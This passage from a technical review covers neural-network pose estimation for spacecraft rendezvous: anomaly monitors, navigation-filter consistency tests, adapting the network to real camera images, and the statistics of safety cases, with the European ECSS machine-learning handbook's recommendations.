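The researchers trained the model on about 500,000 simulated time steps, none of which included a second vehicle at the station. They then simulated 20 approaches with an extra Dragon capsule docked there and 25 without one. A threshold on the score classified 44 of the 45 approaches (98%) correctly.

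With 44 of 45 correct, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is 88% to 99.9%. This assumes the researchers chose the threshold without using the test approaches. However, they set it on 25 normal approaches and mention no others, so the normal approaches in the test were probably the same 25. In that case, only the 20 approaches with the extra capsule are an independent test.

The paper does not state which approach the model misclassified. If the model missed one capsule, its detection rate is 19 out of 20, with an interval from 75% to 99.9%. If it caught all 20, the true rate could still be as low as 83%. These figures do not apply to glare or a damaged lens, because every anomaly was the same kind of object in rendered images.

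The test also doesn't show how early an alarm would come. The researchers classified each approach by its highest score, which is known only when the approach is over. In their example, the score fell as the extra capsule grew larger in the image, so a clear warning might come only at close range.

A planner also used the world model's predictions to choose thruster commands, but it did not use the model's uncertainty. In separate docking tests with this planner, the spacecraft hit the station in 39% of attempts at ports from the training data and 60% of attempts at new ports. Eddy and colleagues suggest slowing or changing the approach as uncertainty rises, but say this remains to be done. Their experiment therefore shows that the model's uncertainty can identify one kind of anomaly, but not that using it prevents collisions.

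### The filter's consistency test

Navigation filters often have a simpler monitor built in. Before using a measurement, the filter compares it with its own prediction and calculates

d² = Δᵀ S⁻¹ Δ

Δ is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. S is the expected covariance of that difference, which combines the uncertainty of both. If the axes are independent, d² is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its expected variance. When the stated uncertainties are correct and errors are normally distributed, d² for a three-component measurement such as position is below 11.3 in 99% of cases. The filter rejects measurements with a higher d².

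Suppose the expected difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on each axis, and the network's position is wrong by 0.3 metres on one axis. If the prediction is correct, the score is

d² = (0.3 / 0.1)² + 0 + 0 = 9

This is below 11.3, so the measurement passes. On one axis, the test accepts any error up to about 0.34 metres, which could matter in the last metre before docking.

A persistent error can do more damage. Suppose the filter moves halfway towards each measurement it accepts, and glare makes the network's error grow by 0.15 metres with each image. The estimate follows the measurements, so the difference between them never exceeds 0.3 metres and the score stays below 9. After ten images, the filter has accepted every measurement, but the network is wrong by 1.5 metres and the filter by about 1.35.

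The test can also reject good measurements. If the filter's estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres but its stated uncertainty is small, a correct measurement scores 25, and the filter discards the measurement that would have corrected it. Without measurements, the filter's uncertainty grows, so it may eventually accept them again.

*Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* (2022) applies this test to SPNv2. The filter uses both the keypoints and the directly regressed pose as measurements. On most lightbox images, one of these is clearly better, and their errors are only weakly correlated, so one can often make up for a failure in the other. The filter checks each keypoint, the position and the orientation separately. If it rejects all of them, it uses its prediction alone.

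The uncertainties in S come from two sources. For each keypoint, the filter uses the spread of the heatmap around its peak. A sharp false peak on a reflection is therefore assigned a small uncertainty. This makes it easier to reject if it is far from the prediction, but gives it more influence if it is accepted. The directly regressed pose has no such spread, so the developers set its uncertainty from errors on renderings. Those errors are smaller than the errors on photographs, so the uncertainty is too low.

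The same kind of test can also be applied to data other than camera images. *The ReSWARM Microgravity Flight Experiments* (2023) describes a 99% test on six acceleration measurements at once, with a limit of 16.8.

Francesch Huc and D'Amico reduce the weight of suspicious measurements instead of discarding them. When the score d² exceeds 11.3, their filter multiplies the measurement's stated covariance by d²/11.3. Suppose the prediction and the measurement each have a variance of 0.005 square metres on every axis, which gives the same expected difference of 0.1 metres. Without this adjustment, an error of 1 metre on one axis would move the estimate by 0.5 metres. Its score is 100, so the filter multiplies the measurement's variance by 8.8, and the estimate moves by 0.10 metres. An error of 10 metres moves it by about 0.01 metres.

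This limits the damage from a large error without completely ignoring measurements that may be right. It does not protect against the 0.3-metre error, which never reaches the threshold.

### Masking, rejecting and changing sensor

The least disruptive response to flare is to ignore the affected pixels. In the design that Gallon and colleagues propose, software first uses the mask to decide whether the image is usable. If it is, the filter uses only information from the unmarked pixels. If not, the craft starts a procedure to recover the camera. The team has not yet worked out how to decide when an image is unusable.

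Masking is easiest when the filter uses separate features, because the filter can then leave out a keypoint hidden by flare and keep the others. A network that regresses the pose from the whole image has no separate keypoints to leave out. Software could black out the flare before the network runs, but the black patch would also be unfamiliar to the network unless its training images included erased patches.

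If the whole measurement is suspect, the filter can skip it and rely on its prediction for a while. How long it can do so depends mostly on how accurate its estimate of the target's velocity is. With an initial uncertainty of 0.1 metres in position and 1 centimetre per second in velocity, the position uncertainty grows to about 0.6 metres after one minute and 3 metres after five. A few rejected images do little harm when the target is 100 metres away, but at 2 metres the craft may have to stop its approach within a minute or two.

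Abandoning the approach after a single alarm would be impractical. If a monitor had a false alarm on 1% of images, independently, 95% of approaches with 300 images would contain at least one. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the share of approaches abandoned because of false alarms to about 0.03%. In practice, false alarms often have a common cause, such as a harmless cloud pattern in the background, so the actual share could be much higher. Waiting for three alarms also gives a real fault more time to affect the estimate.

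If the problem continues, the craft can switch to another sensor. A second camera beside the first may suffer from the same glare because it also faces the Sun. A thermal camera or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is less likely to fail under the same conditions.

Choosing a remedy requires some idea of the cause. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several martingale monitors at once. One compares old and new images, and another compares the quantities the system estimates from them. A worn sensor should mainly change the images, while a new environment should also change the estimated quantities. The first monitor to raise an alarm therefore suggests the cause.

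They tested the remedies on the simulated aircraft. These are the mean squared errors of its position and heading estimates, which were 0.17 before either shift:

| Shift | No action | General retraining | Wrong remedy | Right remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

When the sensor had degraded, the right remedy was to replace it. At the new airport, replacing the sensor hardly helped, and the right remedy was to retrain the network with more weight on recent images. A spacecraft would need to carry a spare sensor, and retraining takes too long to rescue an approach in progress.

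On the free-flyer, the monitors took an average of 23 runs to detect added image noise and 18 to detect a new starting position. Hindy and colleagues note that a sudden dangerous event needs an immediate fallback, while a gradual shift leaves time for repairs between runs.

### Holding position and drifting safely

A spacecraft can pause its approach by holding its position relative to the target, usually at a planned point where operators can check the data before allowing it to continue. Holding takes little fuel if the spacecraft is directly ahead of or behind the target on the same orbit. It still requires measurements, because small errors in position and speed cause the spacecraft to drift.

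For two craft close together on a nearly circular orbit, the drift along the direction of flight over one orbit is

drift = −12π · x − 3T · v

Here x is the craft's height above the target's orbit, v is its forward speed relative to the target at that moment, T is the time of one orbit, and positive drift is forwards. If the craft is 1 metre higher than estimated, it falls about 38 metres further behind in one orbit than expected. If it is moving forwards 1 millimetre a second faster than estimated, it falls 17 metres further behind than expected in a 95-minute orbit. If the target is behind the craft, either error could cause a collision.

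One way to make a trajectory passively safe, so that the craft needs no thrust to stay clear, is to have it circle the target's line of flight. Its height x and sideways distance z then follow

x = A · cos(2πt/T)

z = B · sin(2πt/T)

The two are never zero at the same time. If A and B are both 50 metres, the craft is always 50 metres from the line of flight, and a slow drift along that line carries it around the target instead of into it. The protection lasts as long as the combined effect of errors and outside forces such as air drag stays below 50 metres.

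Reaching this path from a close approach normally requires a thruster firing, and planning that firing requires a good enough position estimate. If glare has already shifted the filter's estimate by more than a metre, a retreat based on it could start in the wrong direction. The craft can reduce this risk by keeping an estimate from before the first suspicious image, predicting its motion forwards from there, and preparing the retreat in advance. It can also stay on a passively safe approach path for as long as possible, so that doing nothing is an acceptable response until the final metres.

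Gough's CORTEX planner checks for violations of a keep-out zone using the estimated position, so if the network places the target too far away, the craft could enter the zone without triggering a retreat. A simple range sensor that does not depend on the camera could trigger the retreat even when the pose network and its monitors miss the error.

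## Adapting the network to images from the real camera

A monitor can keep a bad measurement out of the filter, but the network will make the same mistake on the next similar image. Adaptation changes the network, using images from the real camera or from a similar one in a laboratory. Some methods need only unlabelled images, while others need a few hundred labels or a supply of new ones throughout the mission.

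### Updating the normalisation statistics

The method that changes the network least keeps all the learned weights and replaces only the means and variances stored in the batch normalisation layers. In the earlier example, where glare raised a feature map's mean from 2 to 5, the layer would subtract 5, and its output would centre on zero again.

Dolgov tried this on all six networks with a trained last stage, computing the new statistics from half of each set of photographs and testing on the other half. The rotation error fell for every network, by an average of 0.09 radians (5 degrees) on lightbox and 0.16 radians (9 degrees) on sunlamp. The remaining error was still 52 to 64 degrees on lightbox and 71 to 81 degrees on sunlamp. Position improved more. On sunlamp, the position error fell from 26–41% of the distance to 18–21%.

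The stated uncertainty hardly improved. Coverage on sunlamp was still at most 20%, because the cone sizes were still based on errors on renderings. For one network, the sunlamp error fell by 0.15 radians but coverage did not rise.

The layer also uses the same statistics for every image. If half the images have glare and a mean of 5, and the other half have a mean of 2, the layer subtracts 3.5, which is wrong for both halves. The SPEED+ photographs show the mockup from all sides, but a spacecraft may see one side of its target for many minutes. The new statistics would then partly describe that side.

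### SPNv2's online refinement

Park and D'Amico designed a refinement step for SPNv2 that a spacecraft could run during its mission. It adjusts γ and β, the scale and offset in each normalisation layer, and needs neither labels nor the original renderings. Instead it uses the head that separates the satellite from the background. For each pixel, this head outputs a probability p that the pixel belongs to the satellite, and refinement lowers the loss

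−Σ p · log p

A pixel with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.35 to this loss, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. Gradient descent therefore sharpens the outline by changing the shared features, which the heads that estimate pose also use.

These are the pose scores before and after refinement:

| Version of SPNv2 | Numbers adjusted | Images used | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
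| Smaller, batch normalisation | 106,000 of 12.0 million | 1,024 | 0.142 → 0.122 | 0.230 → 0.198 |
| Larger, group normalisation | 287,000 of 52.5 million | 4,096 | 0.173 → 0.122 | 0.219 → 0.197 |

Group normalisation computes means and variances from each image alone, so it has no stored statistics to update. The smaller version has to re-estimate its statistics as it processes images, and on lightbox it became worse than the unrefined network after nearly 8,000 images. The larger version showed no such decline.

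Park and D'Amico chose when to stop adapting the network by using scores on labelled photographs, which a craft in orbit would not have. The loss can't show when to stop, because a sharp outline lowers it whether or not the outline is correct. Even when pose estimates improved on average, they got worse on many individual images, especially in the sunlamp set.

### Training on translated renderings

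Image translation can produce training images as well as correct a network's calibration. In *Improving satellite pose estimation across domain gap with generative adversarial networks*, Lotti (2023) trained a translation model on a small number of unpaired renderings and photographs from SPEED+. Lotti then used the model to convert the whole rendered set and trained a keypoint network on the result. The median pose error on photographs was 1.4 to 5 times lower than without translation. However, the median is barely affected by the rare large errors that matter most in an approach.

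Image translation has to preserve the satellite's geometry more strictly here than in calibration, because a network trained on images with a displaced antenna learns the wrong position for the antenna.

This method also needs the renderings and the photographs together. So does adversarial training, which the winners of the 2021 competition used to make the network produce similar outputs for both kinds of image. The 47,966 training renderings in SPEED+ take up about 110 gigabytes uncompressed. Liu and Yu, in *Revisiting the Domain Gap Issue in Non-cooperative Spacecraft Pose Tracking*, object that a servicing craft would have to store such a set and receive a new one for each new target. Engineers could adapt the network on the ground instead, but the craft would first have to send them the photographs.

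### Training on the network's own predictions

Liu and Yu's alternative needs only the photographs. Their network locates the keypoints, and a solver finds a group of them that fits a single pose and discards the rest. Projecting the 3D model into the image at that pose then gives a corrected position for every keypoint. If nine of eleven keypoints are right, the pose computed from those nine gives good labels for the other two.

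This works because the satellite's shape is rigid. The two-weight network from earlier has no such constraint. It estimates a distance of 4 for the flare image, and if that estimate becomes the image's label, the loss is zero and training doesn't change the weights.

On SPEED+, self-training lowered the pose score from 0.42 to 0.15 on the lightbox images and from 0.39 to 0.13 on the sunlamp images. Liu and Yu adjusted only the normalisation layers because the labels are unreliable. When they trained all the weights, the average rotation error reached 127 degrees after one epoch, about the same as random guessing.

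The solver cannot detect a wrong pose that fits the keypoints well. If most of the keypoints match a mirrored view of the satellite, the solver discards the few correct ones, and training reinforces the network's mistake.

On SPARK 2024, a competition dataset with photographs taken in sequence, self-training improved the pose score from 0.197 to 0.057, but the predicted keypoints drifted away from the points the network had originally learned. Liu and Yu suspect lens distortion, since the organisers had not released the camera's distortion parameters. Uncorrected distortion would put a similar error into many labels. They reduced the problem by cropping tightly around the satellite and leaving out keypoints beyond the crop, but had no reliable way to measure the drift.

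### Labels from the navigation filter

The navigation filter offers a more independent source of labels, because it combines many images with the equations of motion. Park and D'Amico (2023), in *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations*, used it to train a small network of about 6 million weights. On every tenth image, software uses the filter's updated pose estimate to project the keypoints onto the image, draws a heatmap around each one, and takes one gradient step on all the weights.

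Park and D'Amico tested this on two simulated rendezvous, each lasting two orbits and using 2,371 photographs taken under lightbox conditions. In one, the craft kept a constant distance from a target that turned about one axis. In the other, it approached in a spiral while the target turned about two axes. They stopped some training runs early to imitate weaker networks. The filter's errors fell consistently for networks that had trained for more than 8 of the planned 30 epochs. In the constant-distance rendezvous, the filter's orientation error with a network trained for 10 epochs was about the same as with a fully trained network on renderings.

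The variety of views affected how well the network's improvement carried over to other images. After the constant-distance run, the network had improved on that run's images but not on the lightbox photographs in SPEED+. After the spiral approach, its orientation error on those photographs also fell. Waiting for ten images between training steps also makes the training views more varied, since consecutive frames are nearly identical.

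On a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, one training step took 242 milliseconds, compared with 24 for an ordinary estimate. With an image every five seconds, the computer would train for about a quarter of a second in every 50 seconds. The network has no batch normalisation, so it can train on one image at a time. In Park and D'Amico's earlier work, replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation in the smaller SPNv2 raised its rotation error on lightbox from 6.5 to 12.9 degrees. With the newer, heavier augmentation, the same change to an even smaller SPNv2 lowered the error from 6.3 to 5.3 degrees, so single-image training need not reduce accuracy.

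The filter's estimate must already be close to the truth before training begins. Park and D'Amico also found a lasting bias in the estimated distance, especially in the constant-distance run, where distance is hard to observe. This bias could reinforce itself. If the filter places the target too far away, the labels show the keypoints too close together, and the network learns to reproduce that spacing. Its measurements then agree with the filter's estimate, so the consistency test does not detect the error. The two-orbit runs were too short to show whether this happens, and Park and D'Amico leave the question to future work.

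### A few hundred labelled photographs

Engineers may be able to label some photographs by hand or photograph a mockup. In *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap*, Singh, Chenni and colleagues (2025) combined 47,966 labelled renderings with either 250 or 500 labelled photographs. During training, a small classifier learns to tell the features of photographs from those of renderings, while the main network learns to make them harder to tell apart.

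Similar features are not enough if they imply different keypoint positions in renderings and photographs. The method therefore has two keypoint heads, one of which receives the image's source as an extra input. It minimises

L(uninformed) + λ · [L(uninformed) − L(informed)]

The bracketed term is the advantage the informed head gains from having the image's source as an input. When this term reaches zero, the same rule works for both kinds of image.

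These are the average rotation errors:

| Training | Sunlamp, 250 / 500 labels | Lightbox, 250 / 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Renderings only, no labelled photographs | 76.1° | 65.9° |
| Photographs only | 27.4° / 15.2° | 34.5° / 29.5° |
| Renderings, then photographs | 21.0° / 11.1° | 17.3° / 13.1° |
| Both, with similar features | 17.0° / 9.5° | 17.4° / 11.3° |
| Both, with two heads as well | 11.6° / 7.8° | 11.6° / 9.9° |

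The full method with 250 labelled photographs did better than training on 500 photographs alone. Singh and colleagues describe this as using 5% of the labelled target images, but 250 is about 9% of the sunlamp set and 4% of the lightbox set. Like many other researchers, they supplied the correct box around the satellite.

The starting network was far weaker than Church and Nikolian's, which was also trained only on renderings. A few hundred labels might still improve a network as good as theirs, but probably by much less than the table shows.

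### Rebuilding the target from 400 images

An old satellite may have no accurate 3D model from which to render training images. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) builds the training set from real images of the target instead. It uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the density and colour at any point in a 3D scene. To render a pixel, software follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it, weighted by density. Training adjusts the NeRF until its rendered images match the real ones.

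Each photograph also gets its own list of numbers describing its lighting. Changing these numbers, or adding noise to the weights that produce colour, alters the satellite's appearance without moving its parts. A second NeRF learns the shape more precisely and supplies the outlines. The method used 400 photographs to render the satellite in 48,000 new poses, with 64 appearances for each, and trained SPNv2 on these images.

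The pose scores depended strongly on where the 400 photographs came from:

| Source of the 400 photographs | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral approach under lightbox conditions | 0.109 | 0.191 |
| SPEED+ sunlamp set | 0.291 | 0.096 |

The sunlamp score of 0.096 is for photographs left out of training. Both networks did much better in the kind of light they had already seen, so images from one phase of an orbit may not prepare a network for the next. The photographs differed in more than light, though, because the sunlamp ones covered random orientations and the others followed a single approach.

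SPNv2 trained directly on the 400 approach photographs scored about 2.0, so the generated images were essential. New views alone reduced the scores to 0.168 on lightbox and 0.529 on sunlamp, and varying the appearance accounted for the remaining improvement. With 100 photographs instead of 400, the scores were 0.205 on lightbox and 0.241 on sunlamp, and with 25 they were 0.403 and 0.282. The sunlamp score was worse with 200 photographs than with 100, which suggests that chance affects these results considerably.

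For comparison, Legrand and colleagues trained the same network on 48,000 ordinary renderings, which gave 0.193 on lightbox and 0.295 on sunlamp. When they used a NeRF only to vary the appearance of those renderings, the scores improved to 0.155 and 0.183. The sunlamp result was about as good as the one from using 400 real lightbox photographs. The real photographs helped more on lightbox, which had the same lighting.

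The method still needs a pose for each of the 400 photographs. In the experiments, laboratory equipment supplied the poses, with small errors that the NeRF could partly correct. In orbit, engineers would have to recover the poses from the images or by hand, and a reconstruction from images alone cannot determine the satellite's size. The method is also slow. Training the two NeRFs took 50 minutes on a data-centre processor, and drawing all the images and outlines on one would take about 70 hours at the reported speed.

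### Choosing which images to label during a mission

In a long mission, engineers can keep collecting labels as conditions change. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on the ExoRomper images, starting with the network they had trained on 300 views against empty space. They gave it 100 batches of 20 new images, which mixed space backgrounds, Earth backgrounds and lens flare, with a growing number of faulty pixels. After each batch, a selection method marked some images for labelling. They labelled these images with the true poses and trained the network on them for 200 epochs before the next batch arrived.

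The obvious choice is to label the images with the highest SCOD scores, but these may all show the same problem. Diverse Subsampling using SCOD (DS-SCOD) takes this overlap into account. For each image i, SCOD already calculates a list gᵢ of how quickly the estimate changes with each weight. DS-SCOD looks for a small group of images, with importance cᵢ for each, that makes

‖ Σ gᵢ − Σ cᵢ · gᵢ ‖²

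as small as possible. The first sum covers the whole batch. Images left out have an importance of zero.

For the two-weight network, gᵢ is the pair (width, brightness). Suppose a batch contains two flare images, both (2, 6), and one image in which glow widens the outline, (5, 2). The flare images have the higher SCOD scores, 8ε² against 4.5ε², so if two images are chosen by score alone, both are flare images and the network learns nothing about glow. The batch sums to (9, 14). Counting one flare image twice and adding the glow image gives the same total, so DS-SCOD can represent the batch with those two images.

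Banerjee and colleagues compared five methods. They measured the improvement in the network's loss over the whole sequence, setting the result with no labels at 0% and the result with every image labelled at 100%:

| Method | Share of images labelled | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 5 to 75% | Positive, but the smallest of the three selective methods |
| Highest SCOD scores | 5 to 75% | Better than random choice on average |
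| DS-SCOD | Up to about 60% | About 100% with half the images labelled |
| Every image | 100% | 100% |

Banerjee and colleagues set limits between 5 and 75% for the three selective methods. Random selection and selection by highest score always used the full limit. DS-SCOD did so when the limit was small, but at limits of 40% or more it stopped early because further images added little. Its improvement sometimes slightly exceeded 100%, which they attribute to randomness in training.

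Using half the images still requires about 1,000 labels, more than three times as many as in the original training set. The labels in this test were also exact and arrived immediately, so the test left out two of the main difficulties of a real mission.

### Limits on updates in orbit

Small satellites contact the ground only intermittently. Without compression, 400 SPEED+ photographs take up about 0.9 gigabytes. Sending them at one megabit per second would take two hours, or about twelve ten-minute passes over a ground station, and the spacecraft has to store them until they are sent. Choosing images well, as DS-SCOD does, reduces both the storage needed and the transmission time. An update to the network can be much smaller than the images. All the weights of the smaller SPNv2 take up about 48 megabytes, and the parameters that online refinement adjusts take up 0.4 megabytes.

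Training on board avoids the transmission but needs a suitable computer. Legrand and colleagues consider domain adaptation too demanding for current space-grade hardware. That is fair for methods that train on tens of thousands of images, but less fair for the single refinement steps that Park and D'Amico timed. However, they used a Jetson Nano, which is a commercial board. They note that graphics processors are still rare on spacecraft and that many such boards have not been shown to withstand years of radiation. Even on a desktop processor, one refinement step of the smaller SPNv2 took 1.05 seconds.

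New training can also erase old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the two-weight network, with both weights at 0.5, trains only on the flare image until it gives the correct distance of 2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so the weights end at 0.4 and 0.2:

with flare: 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2

without flare: 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

The network now gets the image with the flare right, but it is off by 40% on an ordinary image it used to get exactly right. Training on both images would have produced the weights 1 and 0, which work for both, so it helps to keep some of the original images on board. Banerjee and colleagues leave methods of preventing such forgetting to future work.

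The network also cannot adapt in time for the first difficult images. At one image every two seconds, collecting the 1,024 images used to adapt the smaller version of SPNv2 would take 34 minutes, and the 4,096 used for the larger one would take more than two hours. Before its final approach, a craft can gather them from a passively safe orbit around the target, where it also gets varied views. But the network will still not have trained on a glint that appears only at close range. Park and D'Amico therefore want the network to be as robust as possible before launch, so that the filter converges and little training is left to do in space.

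Each update changes the network, so earlier test results may not apply. Banerjee and colleagues expect operators to release updates as numbered versions, with time for testing between them, rather than let the network change continuously. The tests should include images the old version handled well, to detect forgetting. Engineers also need to recalibrate the uncertainty regions and recompute the directions stored by SCOD, because both depend on the network's weights. The spacecraft also needs to keep the old version on board in case the new one fails.

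## What the gap means for showing that a spacecraft is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a craft approaching a satellite, the main claim might be that fewer than one approach in 1,000 ends in an unplanned collision. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, an analysis or a design feature. An average error of 1.5 degrees on laboratory photographs can't support any of these claims, because it doesn't show how often an error is large enough to cause a collision.

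### What the safety case must claim

For a craft that steers by a pose network, the smaller claims might look like this:

| Subject | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The craft stays within stated limits on lighting, background and distance | Trajectory analysis, Sun direction from attitude sensors |
| Pose errors | Within those limits, dangerous errors are rare enough | Test images with known poses |
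| Monitor | The monitor detects nearly all dangerous errors in time | Tests on images where the network fails |
| Response | After an alarm, the craft reaches a safe state | Simulated retreats, thruster tests |
| Consequences | An undetected error can do only limited harm | Speed limits, an independent range sensor |

Test images can directly support only the claim about pose errors, and only for the conditions in the images. Engineers also have to define a dangerous error before they count how many occur. A 30-centimetre error is harmless at a range of 50 metres but may cause a collision at 1 metre, so the allowed error has to shrink as the spacecraft gets closer to its target.

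The claims about pose errors and the monitor combine as follows:

chance of an undetected dangerous error = chance of a dangerous error × chance that the monitor misses it

If 2% of approaches contain a dangerous error and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, one approach in 1,000 contains an undetected dangerous error. Showing this directly would take about 3,000 test approaches without an undetected error. Showing the two parts separately takes about 150 approaches without a dangerous error, plus a test in which the monitor catches all of 59 dangerous errors. Each part then has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

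The monitor's miss rate has to be measured separately for each condition in which the network fails. Suppose shadows cause nine out of ten dangerous errors and flare causes the tenth. A monitor that detects every error caused by shadows but none caused by flare misses only 10% of dangerous errors overall. On an approach with flare, it misses every error the flare causes.

### What a failure-free test shows

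If a network fails on a fraction p of images, the chance that it passes n independent test images without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a perception system has no failures in 3,000 test images, its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This bound applies only to the population of images that the engineers sampled for the test.

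Now suppose that 5% of the images on the mission will contain flare and that none of the test images did. The test doesn't rule out failure on every image with flare, so the bound for the mission is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

The actual failure rate may be far lower, because the network may cope with flare perfectly well. But the test provides no evidence of this, and testing more images without flare hardly helps:

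| Test images, with no failures | Bound on the mission's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 without flare | 5.1% |
| 30,000 without flare | 5.0% |
| 3,000 without flare and 300 with flare | 0.18% |

The last row uses 97.5% confidence for each group so that the combined bound holds with 95% confidence. Adding 300 flare images lowers the bound far more than adding 27,000 ordinary ones. This lower bound holds only if the added flare images resemble the flares that the mission's lens will produce and the assumed 5% share of mission images with flare is correct. If 10% of the mission's images contain flare and none of the test images did, the bound is 10.1%.

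Church and Nikolian's combined network, which has the best result on SPEED+, was off by more than 30 degrees on 13 of 9,531 photographs. If those photographs were independent and had played no part in the network's design, the failure rate for similar photographs would be at most 0.22% with 95% confidence. Neither condition holds, because the photographs share ten lighting arrangements and the researchers used them to compare settings.

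Testing alone cannot establish much lower rates. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) quotes a typical aviation requirement that the probability of a catastrophic event should be below one in a billion per flight hour. A direct test would need three billion hours without such an event, or about 340,000 years. The handbook is published by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which ESA, national space agencies and industry associations write common standards.

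### Why neighbouring frames count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that each image is a separate trial. Frames from one approach share the same Sun angle, background and side of the target, so if the network handles one frame, it will probably handle the next. A common approximation for the number of independent images is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames in each approach and ρ measures how strongly failures within an approach go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. These are the results for 3,000 frames without a failure, taken from ten approaches of 300 frames each:

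| ρ | Effective number of images | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A test without failures gives no direct estimate of ρ. Engineers can measure how small errors vary from frame to frame, but large failures may have different causes and last longer. Counting each whole approach as one trial is the cautious choice, and it gives ten trials here.

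Spreading the same 3,000 images over more approaches also helps. With ρ at 0.1, 100 approaches of 30 frames each give an effective number of about 770 and a bound of 0.4%.

The order of the failures matters as much as their number. Suppose a craft takes an image every two seconds and the network fails on 15 out of 300. If the failures are scattered and the filter rejects them, it usually goes no more than four seconds between good measurements. With an uncertainty of 1 centimetre per second in the target's velocity, the position estimate drifts about 4 centimetres in that time. If one flare causes all 15 failures in a row, the filter goes about 30 seconds without a good measurement and the estimate drifts about 30 centimetres. If the filter accepts the bad measurements, the error can be much larger.

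If failures were independent and occurred on 5% of images, 15 in a row would almost never happen, but a single flare can easily cause such a run. The scattered failures and the long flare can have the same failure rate per image, so a requirement that limits this rate should also limit how many failures may occur in a row.

The same 5% can also be spread unevenly across missions. It could mean 15 bad images in every approach, which a good filter might tolerate, or only bad images in one approach out of 20.

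### Writing requirements around the gap

Engineers can start by stating the design domain as conditions the craft can check. For example, the Sun must be at least 60 degrees from the direction the camera points, the background may be empty space or the Earth but not another spacecraft, and the target must be between 2 and 50 metres away. The craft can predict the background from its orbit, but it needs a sensor other than the camera to check the distance.

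The next step is to set a pass mark for each condition, because good results in ordinary light can hide bad ones in flare. If the network fails on 0.05% of ordinary images and 4% of images with flare, and flare appears in 5% of images, the overall failure rate is about 0.25%, and the network would meet an overall requirement of 0.3%.

Testing each condition separately takes many images. Five Sun angles, three backgrounds and four distances make 60 combinations. If 3,000 independent images are divided equally among them, each combination gets 50, and even with no failures in those 50, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% for every combination would take 180,000 images, about 19 times the number of photographs in SPEED+. Engineers therefore have to concentrate on the combinations where failure is most likely or most dangerous.

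Stress tests go beyond the design domain, for example by moving the Sun inside the excluded cone or making the foil more reflective than expected. The network may fail these tests, which are meant to show how quickly accuracy falls outside the limits and whether the monitor and the fallback respond correctly.

In a simulator, engineers can search for rare failures efficiently with subset simulation, one of the methods that ECSS lists for statistical testing. They might simulate 1,000 approaches with random lighting and keep the 100 with the largest errors. They then make small random changes to those 100, keeping only variants that are at least as bad, until they have 1,000 again. Each round reaches cases about ten times as rare:

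0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The search produces 100 examples from the worst 0.1% of cases in about 2,800 simulations, while ordinary random sampling would need about 100,000. But the search cannot find failures caused by effects that the simulator leaves out, such as a reflection the renderer does not draw.

A monitor's miss rate is hard to measure when the network is good, because there are few failures to test it on. Church and Nikolian's network had 13 large failures, and even a monitor that caught all of them could still miss up to 21% of such failures, at 95% confidence. Engineers can provoke more failures with harsher lighting, but those may be easier to detect than a mirrored pose in an ordinary-looking image. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed about half the errors even when used together, so a safety case should not assume a low miss rate without testing.

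Finally, engineers can limit what a wrong pose can cause. If a craft moving at speed v receives an alarm after t seconds and brakes at a rate a, it travels

v·t + v²/(2a)

before it stops. At 5 centimetres per second, with an alarm after 20 seconds and braking at 1 centimetre per second squared, this is 1 metre plus 12.5 centimetres. A craft that starts 2 metres from the target would stop in time, and the monitor would have about 37 seconds to raise the alarm. A speed limit therefore turns a vague requirement to detect errors quickly into a specific deadline. The craft has to enforce the limit without relying on the network, for example by using accelerometers to track how much its thrusters have changed its speed. Otherwise a wrong pose could cause it to accelerate.

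### What the European space handbook recommends

ECSS published its handbook in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. The handbook notes that existing ECSS requirements on software quality suit deterministic control programs better than learned ones.

ECSS advises engineers to define the operational design domain and compare the dataset with it. An image dataset should cover the range of brightness and backgrounds the mission will meet, including worst cases and unusual combinations. Engineers should also test separately on subsets that are especially difficult or important, such as images in low light. They should use the final test set only once and keep augmented images out of it.

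ECSS considers both renderings and laboratory images imperfect substitutes for flight images. Engineers have to assess how well renderings represent flight images. Laboratory images come from real equipment, but the temperature and light differ from those in space.

ECSS recommends testing the network on out-of-distribution images to see how it behaves, and testing the whole system on them to see whether the backups respond correctly. During the mission, operators should watch for data drift, in which the inputs gradually or suddenly move away from those in the test set. One example in the handbook is a worn camera sensor that makes images too dark for the software to find a docking target.

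The handbook recommends retraining on the ground over retraining in orbit, and does not cover on-board training. A craft that trains its own network during an approach, as Park and D'Amico have proposed, would therefore need assurance methods that the handbook does not provide. Before switching to a new version of a network, operators can run it alongside the old one without using its output, a practice called shadow deployment, and compare the two.

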